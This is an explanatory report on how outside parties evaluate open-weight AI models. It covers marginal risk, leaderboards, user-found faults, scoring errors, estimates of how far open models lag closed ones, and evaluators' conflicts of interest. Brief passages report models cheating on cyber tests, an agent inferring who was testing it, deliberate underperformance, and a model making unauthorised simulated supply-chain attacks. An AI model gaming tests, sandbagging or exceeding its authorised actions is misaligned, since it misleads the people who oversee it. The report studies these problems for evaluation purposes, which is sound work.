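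Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI. An assessor can run two models on the same test, but to estimate total risk they must guess how many people would attempt an attack and how many would succeed. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used marginal risk as its standard for restricting open weights. NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence to justify restrictions then or to rule them out in future.

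Providers now use this reasoning to justify releases. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss added little to the biological risk from existing open-weight models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that releasing Meta's coding model was unlikely to create "additional risk" of two catastrophic outcomes, mainly biological. Reflection AI rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offence. The rating depends partly on whether a model materially expands the threats "relative to comparable open-weight models".

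The main objection is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose a search engine alone would provide helpful answers to 30 of the 200 questions in the earlier example, and a rule allows any release that adds no more than 10. Eleven releases could raise the total from 30 to 140, and Model A would raise it to 150. Every provider would have followed the rule, but someone seeking to misuse the models could get five times as many helpful answers. OpenAI warns of this in its own study and recommends considering total risk as well.

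*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. In one example, Model A adds 120 helpful answers over a search engine but only 10 over the best existing model. The paper finds that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use, so two companies can both report "low marginal risk" and mean very different things.

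Reflection AI's biology tests show how far the newer baseline has risen. Beam scored 48.5% on a test of practical molecular biology, eighth among 13 open-weight models. SecureBio puts the median expert's score below 33%, and the weakest of the 13 models scored 43%. Answering questions is much easier than doing laboratory work, so these scores don't show that the models could replace an expert. But a new model could score well above the median expert on this test and still appear to add nothing beyond existing open-weight models.

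GovAI found that some companies' safety policies let them weaken their protections if a competitor releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The EU's Code of Practice also gives legal weight to comparisons with other models, through its provisions on "similarly safe or safer" models. If companies compare themselves with the least careful competitor, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them.

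A fair comparison should count only the capabilities a misuser can actually get. A closed model may be more capable than a new open one, but if it refuses to build exploits and its provider monitors accounts, misusers can't reach much of that ability. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that had no refusals in biology, on the assumption that attackers could get similar help through jailbreaks or by splitting a dangerous request into harmless parts. If o3's safeguards in fact worked well, that assumption makes the added risk look smaller. The study also modified gpt-oss but not the rival open-weight models, which makes the added risk look larger. The Apertus team made a more even comparison in its tests on child sexual abuse, and found that its modified models complied no more readily than existing modified models of the same size.

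Equal test scores don't guarantee zero marginal risk either. Reflection AI says that Beam needs three to four times less computing power to run than many models in its class. A model that is cheaper to run makes the same abilities available to more people, both legitimate users and misusers. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison leaves out such differences in ease of use.

Critics disagree about what should replace or supplement the comparison. The Centre for Future Generations objects that OpenAI's standard was "a moving target" and that the company applied it without outside oversight, although METR and others had commented on the tests. Özcan and colleagues propose release tiers based on demonstrated safety, which would not loosen each time a competitor published a model. The tiers would still need revision, because the harm a model can do also depends on society's defences.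 Better screening of DNA orders, for example, could make the same biological knowledge less dangerous.

A fixed limit is most justified for the first model that would cross it. Once that model's weights are public, blocking an equally capable successor achieves much less, and the marginal comparison becomes more persuasive. NTIA similarly argues that restrictions work best before a capability appears in any open-weight model. It uses the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open one matching it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that this gap averaged about four months.

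## What do users, leaderboards and community tests add?

Government institutes and specialist firms test a few leading models, mostly for severe risks. Many other people use models, and some publish what they learn. Their reports cover far more models and tasks than formal evaluations do, but nobody plans which ones get covered, and many reports don't explain how the person got the result.

### What people publish about a model

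Preference leaderboards rank models by asking visitors which of two answers they prefer. Other testers run standard benchmarks and share the scores. Users report faults on the sites where they downloaded a model, or describe on blogs and social media how it handled their daily work. Some publish modified versions of a model, which can also be evidence. For example, the hundreds of gpt-oss versions without safeguards show that outsiders could remove the safeguards.

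Shared benchmark results can appear quickly. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 24 October 2026, Beijing time. Within about a day, Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported the first scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The model scored 95% on one cyber benchmark, against 58% for Kimi K3, and 64% on Artificial Analysis's overall cyber index, against 41%. This was before the planned release of the weights on 4 November, and about six weeks before UK AISI's report. The scores are cruder evidence than UK AISI's tests on simulated networks, but they already gave people a reason to look closely at Moonshot's claim that it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

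Outside evaluators do not always score a model lower than its provider does. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work done through typed commands, Moonshot scored its K3.1 Pro at 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis scored K3.1 Pro at 67% and ranked it first.

Few individuals can run the largest models themselves. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. Most people therefore try such models through a hosted service, and a fault they report may come from the service rather than the model.

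Willison is also known for an informal test in which he asks a model to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. Anyone can judge the result at a glance. When he tried it on an earlier Kimi model, the pelican was quite good but the pedals were detached from the bicycle. In *技术至上的kimi，遇到了全球化难题*, a column on the Chinese technology site DoNews, 数智奔流 (2026) explains that the subject was useful partly because the web had few such pictures for a model to copy. People now routinely run the test when a model launches, so a provider could easily train for it.

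### How votes become a ranking

The best-known preference leaderboard is Chatbot Arena. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how it works. A user writes a prompt, reads answers from two models whose names the site hides, and picks the more helpful one. The site then uses a statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, to find the scores that best fit all the votes. The method assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their scores, *R*:

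P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose users compare models A and B 1,000 times and prefer A 640 times, with no ties. The odds in A's favour are 640 to 360, or about 1.78. A's lead is 400 × log₁₀(1.78), or about 100 points. If B leads a third model, C, by the same margin, A is 200 points ahead of C. The formula predicts that users would prefer A to C 76% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. A leaderboard can therefore rank hundreds of models without testing every pair.

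Ranks can make small differences look important. GDPval-AA, a benchmark of work tasks, also reports scores of this kind, called Elo scores. According to Franzen, Opus 5.5 came first with 1,866 points and K3.1 Pro third with 1,846. On the usual scale, a 20-point gap means the leader would win about 53% of direct comparisons. K3.1 Pro's 312-point lead over Kimi K3 is much more meaningful, because it corresponds to winning about 86% of them.

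A high rank also applies only to the kind of task that people voted on. In July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 1,679 points on Frontend Code Arena, a leaderboard for programming the visible parts of websites, and became the first open-weight model to top it. In the same month, CAISI and UK AISI found the model far behind the leading American models at cyberattacks. Someone who saw only the leaderboard could easily have overestimated the model's cyber abilities.

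The voters are volunteers who write their own prompts, so they represent neither the public nor any particular group of professionals. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that models may become too closely fitted to the formats and subjects popular on the site. Voters may also reward style, since a person who cannot check a medical answer can still see that it is long, friendly and neatly laid out. In 2024 the site's operators began estimating how much length and formatting influence votes and removing that effect from the scores, but this method cannot correct for features they do not measure.

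Preference votes are especially poor evidence of safety. If a user makes a dangerous request and only one of the two models refuses, the user will probably vote for the one that answered. A provider that trained its model to win such votes would be training it to refuse less.

### Private variants and the Llama 4 episode

Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and that the public could not download. Chatbot Arena's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer, and changed their rules to make results fairer and easier to reproduce. They also tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

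Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that Chatbot Arena let a small group of favoured providers test several variants privately and publish only their preferred variant's score. The main beneficiaries were Meta, Google and Amazon. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, the same as A's lead over B in the example above. The researchers also submitted their own variants to Chatbot Arena itself and found that a provider could gain an advantage even by submitting identical variants.

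Most of a 100-point gain must come from real differences between the variants rather than luck. If a provider submitted ten identical copies of a model and each received 1,000 votes against equally good opponents, each score would have a standard error of about 11 points, and the best of the ten would be about 17 points too high on average. The operators disputed the simulation. A provider's score is partly justified if it tests ten variants and releases the best one. The score is misleading if the provider releases a different variant, as Meta did, or if the winning variant is better only at pleasing Arena's voters.

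*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that open-weight models got less attention from voters. Together, 83 open-weight models received about 30% of the site's data, while Google and OpenAI each received about 20%. With fewer votes, a model's score is less certain and its provider learns less about what voters like.

Testing before release continued after the 2025 reforms. In October 2026 a reviewer who posts as Lumina described trying K3.1 Pro through Arena before the model launched. Such testing is reasonable if Arena later publishes a separate score for the version people can download.

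### Faults that users found

Users are good at finding faults that appear rarely in ordinary work. DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025, and within days users reported that the model sometimes inserted the Chinese character 极 ("extreme") into unrelated text, including program code, where one stray character can stop a program from running. An evaluator who asks a few hundred short questions could easily miss the problem, but a company that generates code all day would soon run into it. In September DeepSeek published new weights, V3.1-Terminus, and listed stray characters and the mixing of Chinese and English among the problems it had addressed, but the original weights still have the fault.

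Other faults appear only when a model is used with separate software. In January 2025 Unsloth, a company that makes software for training open models, found mistakes in the files that came with Microsoft's Phi-4. One setting gave the wrong marker for the end of the model's reply, so programs that relied on it might not stop the reply in the right place. Because Unsloth had the files, it could diagnose and repair the fault without Microsoft's help. It published a corrected copy, and Microsoft then updated its own files.

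The complaints about Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 were harder to diagnose. Subscribers found that the model used up their allowances very quickly. When one user asked it to review the structure of a software project, it started five "sub-agents", extra copies that work on parts of a task. They exhausted a five-hour allowance in little more than ten minutes, according to *Kimi半年三次道歉* (2026), an article in the business magazine *China Entrepreneur* (中国企业家杂志). Moonshot had cut the price per token by a third, but developers found that the same task took 1.6 to 2.4 times as many tokens as with Kimi K3. On those figures, a task cost 7% to 60% more than before.

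Moonshot apologised on 26 October, two days after the launch, accepting that the problem was its own and that it should have acted earlier. It restored 25% of subscribers' monthly allowance and said that it was reducing unnecessary sub-agent calls and shortening the model's output. Complaints continued. On 2 November, *Kimi 半年三次道歉*, an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), reported that users with unused allowance were being turned away at busy times.

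These complaints concerned the hosted service, since the weights were not yet public. Part of the problem was probably the model itself. According to 钛媒体, K3.1 Pro generated about 150 million tokens to complete Artificial Analysis's main set of tests, while the median model generated 87 million. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy would need more computing time to generate that extra text.

Users often cannot tell which part of a product is at fault. When 数智奔流 asked K3.1 Pro for a short video of the cycling pelican, the task used almost 6% of the monthly allowance. The itemised record showed that the model used only 0.13 percentage points of this, and a plugin (a separate tool that the service calls) used the rest. A user who saw only the total would have blamed the model.

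Community tests also include tasks that no laboratory is likely to choose. 数智奔流 asked for a courtyard in the style of Suzhou, a city known for its gardens, with a loquat tree, a wicker chair and a table. The second attempt had a fan hanging in the air and fruit embedded in the tree's roots. *China Entrepreneur* describes a developer who had the model build a desktop program. The model took about six hours, and found and fixed three problems without help. Such accounts are a poor guide to how often the model succeeds, because people are more likely to write about results that impressed or annoyed them than about ordinary ones.

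### Alleged payments for praise

Accounts of daily use are much weaker evidence if the provider has secretly paid for them. On 24 October 2026, Elshayib, a user of the social network X, alleged that Moonshot was paying people with large followings outside China to promote K3.1 Pro and asking them not to label the posts as paid. According to 数智奔流, the alleged terms required participants to submit their text for approval. The instructions also suggested ways of comparing the model with Claude Opus 5.5.

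Nobody had verified the documents when 数智奔流 wrote about them on 29 October, and it was unclear whether they came from Moonshot or from an outside agency. Moonshot had not responded to the allegation by the following day, according to 中国企业家杂志. Its silence is weak evidence either way, because a company may not comment while it investigates or if its lawyers advise against it.

The dispute also affected reviewers who said nobody had paid them. X requires a "Paid Partnership" label on paid posts, and it penalised several accounts that had written about the model. One of them, Lumina, denied receiving payment or early access from Moonshot. Some reviewers said they had to add the label before they could recover their accounts or appeal. They then deleted the posts so that their followers would not think they had taken money. X had not explained how it chose the accounts. If what the reviewers said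 is true, readers lost some honest reviews and saw false labels on others.

Even if the allegation is true, it does not show that K3.1 Pro is a bad model. Artificial Analysis gave it high scores, which did not depend on posts on X. But the number of enthusiastic posts about the launch is weak evidence of the model's quality, since readers cannot tell which ones somebody paid for.

### Why many users do not amount to much scrutiny

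Advocates of open-source software often argue that a program becomes safer when many people can inspect it, but this works only if some of them do. The Heartbleed flaw went unnoticed for about two years in OpenSSL, a free security program that a large share of the world's websites relied on. A model's weights are much harder to inspect than a program. Nobody can find a dangerous ability by reading a list of numbers, so someone has to test the model for it.

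User reports are more likely to reveal faults that appear in ordinary use than dangerous capabilities. Suppose 10 million people each have one conversation a day with a model. A fault that appears once in 100,000 ordinary conversations will appear about 100 times a day, and somebody will probably report it within a week. Suppose the model can also give accurate help with a biological weapon. If one user in 10,000 asks for such help, 1,000 people will see an answer. If one in 100 of those can tell whether the answer is right, only ten people will know about the danger. Some of them may keep quiet because they want to use the answer, and others because they fear that a report would spread dangerous information or get them into legal trouble.

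Most users have no reason to test a model for dangers such as biological risk. A hotel company wants to know whether a model answers guests correctly and has little reason to test its knowledge of viruses. Few users have the training to judge the answers to such tests, or the hardware to test a modified version of a large model. Users who probe a hosted service may also lose their accounts. More users add little if they all ask similar questions, so a model with a thousand times as many downloads as another may not have been seriously tested for biological risk any more often.

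Download counts roughly indicate how many people a fault could affect. A widely used model therefore deserves more testing, but its popularity is not evidence that anyone has tested it. The EU's Code of Practice mentions community evaluations as one way for a provider to monitor a model after release. These work well for common faults, which users notice and can describe. For rare and severe harms, a lack of complaints is very weak evidence of safety, even if the model has millions of users.

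## How far can outside results be trusted?

Formal evaluations avoid many of the weaknesses of votes and user reports, but their scores can still be wrong. Most common errors have a predictable effect, either raising scores or lowering them, so a reader who knows which error is likely can often tell whether a model's score is too high or too low.

| Source of error | Usual effect on a capability score | Check |
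|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Too low | Repeat the test with better tools and a larger budget |
| Test questions in the training data | Too high | Use private or newly written questions |
| Private tests with hidden faults | Unknown | Let a second evaluator inspect or run them |
| Model compression | Too low | Compare with the uncompressed weights |
| Faulty or altered hosting | Usually too low | Compare with a copy on the evaluator's own servers |
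| Small samples | Either | Make more attempts and publish the margin of error |
| Cheating by the model | Too high | Read the record of what the model did |
| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | Examine the model's internal activity or train it further |

### Set-ups and test questions

An agent test needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and returns the result of each step. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. The developer MiniMax reported that its model's score on another agent test differed by 23 percentage points depending on which interface testers used to reach the model. Many gaps between leading models' scores are smaller than this.

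Scores also depend on the computing budget. UK AISI found that raising the usual limits changes how capable an agent appears and how fast the best models seem to improve. An evaluator can check for this effect by doubling the budget. If the score is still rising, the published figure is only a lower bound. Refusals can also be mistaken for inability. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's narrow cyber tasks, and the institute got past this by asking again.

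Questions that a model has already seen cause the opposite error. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. According to Epoch AI, all of them date from 2024 or later and already have public fixes. A recent model may have read about some of these flaws in training, while an older model could not have. The benchmark may therefore slightly exaggerate how fast models are improving at attacking unfamiliar software.

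Private tests reduce this problem, but outsiders can't check them for badly written tasks or wrong answers. In May 2026 CAISI said it planned to publish an in-depth description of PortBench, its private software test. That would help, but having a second institute run the test would help more.

CAISI's private questions may also have been more exposed in some tests than in others. It ran the Chinese models on servers it controlled but reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so its questions went to outside companies only when it tested American models. Nothing suggests that anyone misused the questions, but a leak would make open-weight models look further behind than they are.

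### The same model on different hosts

Evaluators who can't run a large model themselves often rent it from a hosting company. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) began to measure how much this affects test results. It ran the official weights of three models on its own servers and ran the same tests on commercially hosted versions of those models.

On a test of software tool use, gpt-oss-120b scored 37% on the reference servers but only 22% with some hosts. On difficult academic questions, the most restrictive hosts of GLM-5.2 got half the reference score or less. DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores varied much less between hosts. Most matched the reference score, and DeepSeek's own service scored slightly higher.

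The causes were mostly mundane. Some hosts limited the length of replies, which cut GLM-5.2 off before it finished reasoning. Others misread the model's requests to use tools, or let it reason less than the tester had requested. Epoch AI found similar faults when it ran several open models through different hosts on GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test. Some hosts rejected requests or returned empty replies, which Epoch AI counted as wrong answers in this experiment. Amazon's Bedrock service never received the setting for how hard gpt-oss should reason, so the model did equally well at all three levels.

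Microsoft had a similar problem in August 2025. Willison reported that its Azure service scored only 80% with gpt-oss-120b because outdated software ignored the same setting. Microsoft then fixed the problem. Epoch AI also found that hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models. This is a problem for evaluators, who want to test a model as soon as it comes out.

The best way to check a host is to compare it with a reference copy of the model, repeating each test enough times to separate faults from chance. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* sets between 3 and 25 repeats for each test, and counts a host as different only if its 95% confidence interval excludes the reference. It also dates each result, because hosts change their software. Evaluators without the hardware to run a reference copy can at least use one host throughout. *Not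 pinning your OpenRouter provider* includes the view that this is the best practice available with outside hosts, though not ideal. UK AISI says it didn't use the developers' own services to run GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, but it doesn't say how it ran them, so readers can't judge whether hosting lowered the scores.

Compression can lower scores even on an evaluator's own servers. CAISI checked its compressed copy of GLM-5.2 partly by reproducing Z.ai's score on GPQA-Diamond, which has only 198 questions. At a score of 91.4%, the standard error is √(0.914 × 0.086 / 198), or 2.0 percentage points, which matches CAISI's figure. The check would catch a serious fault but could easily miss a loss of three or four points. A stronger check would be to run the uncompressed model on some of the long agent tasks, but this would need about twice as much memory.

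### Cheating and test awareness

In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that exploits a mistake in the test gets credit for a skill it hasn't shown. Epoch AI warns that models with web access may also find the test questions online. Evaluators can catch much of this by reading transcripts, which record each step of a run, but the transcripts of long agent runs are tedious to read in full. UK AISI has released a tool, Transect, to help with this.

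A model may also work out that it is being tested. In April 2026 UK AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated test environment. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified UK AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. This doesn't show that the agent behaved differently, but a model that knows who is testing it could refuse more requests than usual or hide an ability. UK AISI has compared ten methods of detecting deliberate underperformance, but evaluators still have no check as simple as repeating a test on another server.

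### What small samples can show

In the joint CAISI and UK AISI test, Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe result on ExploitBench, in none of 41 tasks. Its true success rate could still be above zero. If the model has a probability *p* of succeeding at each task, the chance of 41 failures is (1 − *p*)^41. This falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/41) ≈ 7%

The 7% figure is a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound. If the true rate were higher, 41 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

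Kimi K3 also completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts. A two-sided 95% interval leaves out rates that would make the result surprisingly high or surprisingly low, with 2.5% on each side:

- The lower limit is the rate at which at least one success would occur 2.5% of the time: 1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.3%.
- The upper limit is the rate at which at most one success would occur 2.5% of the time: (1 − *p*)^10 + 10*p*(1 − *p*)^9 = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 45%.

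Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. That is reasonable for ten fresh starts on one network. The 41 tasks differ in difficulty, so the 7% is better read as an upper limit on the average success rate across similar tasks. All the tasks involve one component of one browser, and the model had a fixed budget and no further training. The limit is therefore weak evidence about attacks on other software or by better-equipped attackers.

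Ten attempts can still reveal a large difference. The most reliable closed model completed the same attack seven times in ten. If it and Kimi K3 were equally good, results at least this far apart would occur only about 2% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). For the next-best model, which succeeded six times, the figure is about 6%. Ten attempts are too few to detect smaller differences. On UK AISI's newer range with antivirus software, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded three times in ten and Claude Mythos 5 twice, so Kimi's true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65% and Claude's anywhere from 3% to 56%.

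Failures on the hardest range are also less reassuring than they look. Twelve failures in a row leave a one-sided 95% upper limit of 22% on the success rate. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 straight failures. Long attacks are expensive to repeat that often, so it makes sense to concentrate attempts where the result is least certain. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop for this purpose.

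### Why did GLM-5.2's score change?

GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score rose from 21.4% to 24%, and neither CAISI's own report nor the joint assessment explains why. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the higher score as 24.4%.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two scores. CAISI gives a standard error of 0.9 points for the first score. If the second has the same standard error and the scores come from separate runs, the standard error of the difference is √(0.9² + 0.9²), or about 1.3 points. A gap of 3 points or more would then arise by chance about 2% of the time.

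A small change in the set-up could easily have caused the difference. CAISI wrote its own version of ExploitBench and used an option called AutoNudge, which presumably prompts an agent to continue when it stops early. *ExploitBench* (2026), a blog article about the benchmark, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 9.90 out of 16 (about 62%) with AutoNudge and 9.55 (about 60%) without it on the public leaderboard. The same model scored 57.2% on CAISI's version with AutoNudge. Differences of two to five points between set-ups therefore seem normal, but the joint assessment doesn't describe its ExploitBench settings in enough detail to identify the cause.

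Unclear dates are another reason for caution. CAISI's report of 8 July gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so either CAISI edited the report later or one of the dates is wrong. The joint assessment is marked as updated on 12 August but doesn't list the changes. A short change log in each document might have resolved both problems.

The discrepancy doesn't affect the ranking, because Kimi K3 scored well above either figure for GLM-5.2. But a three-point difference between scores from different CAISI reports isn't meaningful.

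### How CAISI combines its tests

CAISI turns many test results into one score with item response theory, a method first developed to compare people who sit exams. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Chatbot Arena's formula for votes has the same form, with an opposing model in place of the task. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, which lets it compare models that took partly different tests.

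On CAISI's published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or a chance of about 91%. The same lead raises a 10% chance to 53%, but a 90% chance to only 99%, so a large difference in ability can make little difference to scores on an easy test.

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI gave the model 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, each with a margin of 28. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. The margins cover random variation but not the possibility that the statistical model behind the scores is wrong. That model assumes that one number describes an AI system's ability at every task, which fits V4 Pro poorly. The table compares the two systems' odds on six of CAISI's tests. It leaves out mathematics,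 where both scored so close to 100% that rounding distorts the ratios.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5's odds relative to V4 Pro's |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 71% | 5.2 times |
| PortBench | 44% | 78% | 4.5 times |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46% | 79% | 4.4 times |
| GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 96% | 2.7 times |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 81% | 1.5 times |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 79% | 1.3 times |

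These ratios are lower than the overall figure of 14 partly because each test mixes easy and hard tasks, which shrinks the apparent difference. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is still large.

Brand and Lambert (2026, *Latest open artifacts (#21)*) object that the first three tests account for most of V4 Pro's deficit. CAISI weighted five fields equally, and the benchmarks within each field equally. If it applied those weights to the nine benchmarks in its V4 Pro table, these three carried half the total weight. Brand and Lambert also point out that CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on V4 Pro and estimated the rest, and that it scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the official leaderboard.

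CAISI has a good answer to the first objection. It chose its tests before it saw the results, and two of the three use questions that aren't public. Dropping them would leave out the tests that developers would find hardest to train for. The ARC-AGI-2 scoring matters little to the comparison, because CAISI used the same method for every model in its table. The partial cyber test is a more serious weakness, since CAISI doesn't say how many of the 285 tasks it ran.

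Brand and Lambert also argue that simple, standard scaffolds hide what models can do with the coding products they trained on. CAISI's uniform set-up makes the results comparable, but it is fair to each model only if it lowers all their scores by about the same amount. In Epoch AI's figures, the scaffold mattered somewhat more for Kimi K2 Thinking than for GPT-5. This suggests that open models may lose slightly more, but two models are too few to settle it. Brand thinks the best open models are closer to the closed ones than Lambert thinks they are.

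### How far behind are open models?

CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind, based on a comparison with GPT-5. Other estimates of the lag are shorter. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on Artificial Analysis's general index, according to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). In July 2026, UK AISI put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

The estimates differ less when they cover the same model and the same kind of task. For CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, the figure in the table is the time back to the release of the closed model that CAISI judged most similar.

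| Evaluator and test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, all fields | About 8 months | About 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | Not given | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, narrow cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |
| yaroslavvb, general index | Not given | 3.4 months |

The two institutes agree closely on GLM-5.2's narrower cyber skills. V4 Pro did worse in UK AISI's simulated network than the headline range suggests. It fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for V4 Pro therefore looks less extreme than its critics imply. V4 Pro was also weaker than GLM-5.2 in these tests, so its lag is a poor estimate for open models in general.

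Epoch AI's estimates also depend on what it compares. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) averages the lag of the best open models released since January 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and American models found an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. In 2026 the two comparisons involve many of the same models, so most of the difference probably comes from the longer period covered by the second. On cyber tasks alone, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) places GLM-5.3 further behind than UK AISI had found GLM-5.2 to be on narrow tasks.

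The most recent estimates agree no better than earlier ones. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Five days later, UK AISI reported that the cyber gap had "broadly held".

Evaluators disagree about whether the gap is narrowing. UK AISI found that the cyber gap narrowed from 6–10 months in most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. CAISI's chart, as Brand and Lambert describe it, shows the overall gap widening. Epoch AI reported an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, a change too small to indicate a clear trend.

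Single-model estimates are also less precise than they look. Epoch AI's index gives Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with a confidence interval of 148.4 to 159.3. That range runs from just below GPT-5, released more than eight months before Kimi K2.6, to about the level of GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after it. Errors in the index probably affect similar models in similar ways, so the gap between two models is more certain than their separate intervals suggest. Even so, a lag given to the exact month for a single model is too precise.

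A lag in months also depends on how fast the closed models were improving. On CAISI's scale, the best American models gained roughly 200 points in the six months from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, then about 260 in the next two and a half months, up to GPT-5.5. The same gap in ability can therefore correspond to very different lags. All these estimates measure how old a closed model's abilities were when an open model matched them, so they don't show how soon an open model will match today's best. UK AISI warned in July that its estimate didn't predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that closed models had made that spring.

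The cyber estimates are the most relevant to cyber defence, and most fall between four and seven months. The shorter end is safer to plan around, because UK AISI made no special effort to bring out the open models' full ability.

### Do evaluators have conflicts of interest?

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and its reports on open-weight models have focused on Chinese ones. When the Kimi K3 assessment came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as evidence of American leadership in AI. The government may gain prestige if Chinese models look weak, but it may also gain a stronger case for restricting them if they look dangerous. A high score on a cyber test supports restrictions but undermines the claim of American leadership, so it is hard to predict whether a biased CAISI would overstate or understate the models' abilities.

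CAISI tested the American models' capabilities with their filters off and their safeguards with the filters on. It discloses both choices and has a good reason for each. But the combined results show the American models at their most capable and at their safest, and no ordinary customer gets both in one product.

There is also evidence against a simple national bias. Some of CAISI's findings favoured Chinese models, such as V4 Pro's low running costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to public hijacking attacks. Its estimate of how far GLM-5.2 lags in cyber capability is also no larger than UK AISI's.

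UK AISI has a different conflict of interest. It has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft and works voluntarily with Anthropic and OpenAI, all of which sell closed models. It relies on such companies for access to models before release, so it has some reason not to embarrass them. It has still published unwelcome findings, including a September 2026 report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

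Private money can create similar problems. When Epoch AI compared hosts, OpenRouter, a marketplace for rented models, paid for the computing used on its platform. Epoch AI disclosed this and says it kept full editorial control. Its article also lists faults at several hosts it reached through OpenRouter, so the funding doesn't seem to have led to a flattering result.

Agreement between evaluators is weaker evidence if they share methods. CAISI runs its agent tests with Inspect, software that UK AISI created, and the two institutes produced the Kimi K3 assessment together. A fault in Inspect could mislead both. Suppose each institute has a 20% chance of reaching a wrong conclusion. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong 4% of the time. That rises to about 11% if half of each institute's 20% comes from a shared fault.

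Results from different tests are therefore especially useful. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also ranks Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 solved at least one challenge in the CyScenarioBench suite, where GLM-5.2 had solved none, but Kimi K3 solved none in a harder suite. Although Irregular has worked with UK AISI on the effect of computing budgets, a faulty task in ExploitBench or in UK AISI's simulated network could not have produced Irregular's result.

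## How does European Union law treat outside evaluations?

EU law regulates a model's provider, not the outsiders who test it, but it gives outside evaluations a role before and after release. Even a result the provider never asked for can change what the provider has to do.

The AI Act contains little about outside evaluators. Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The Code includes a warning that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance (Zacherl 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition). The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

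### What open-source providers are excused from

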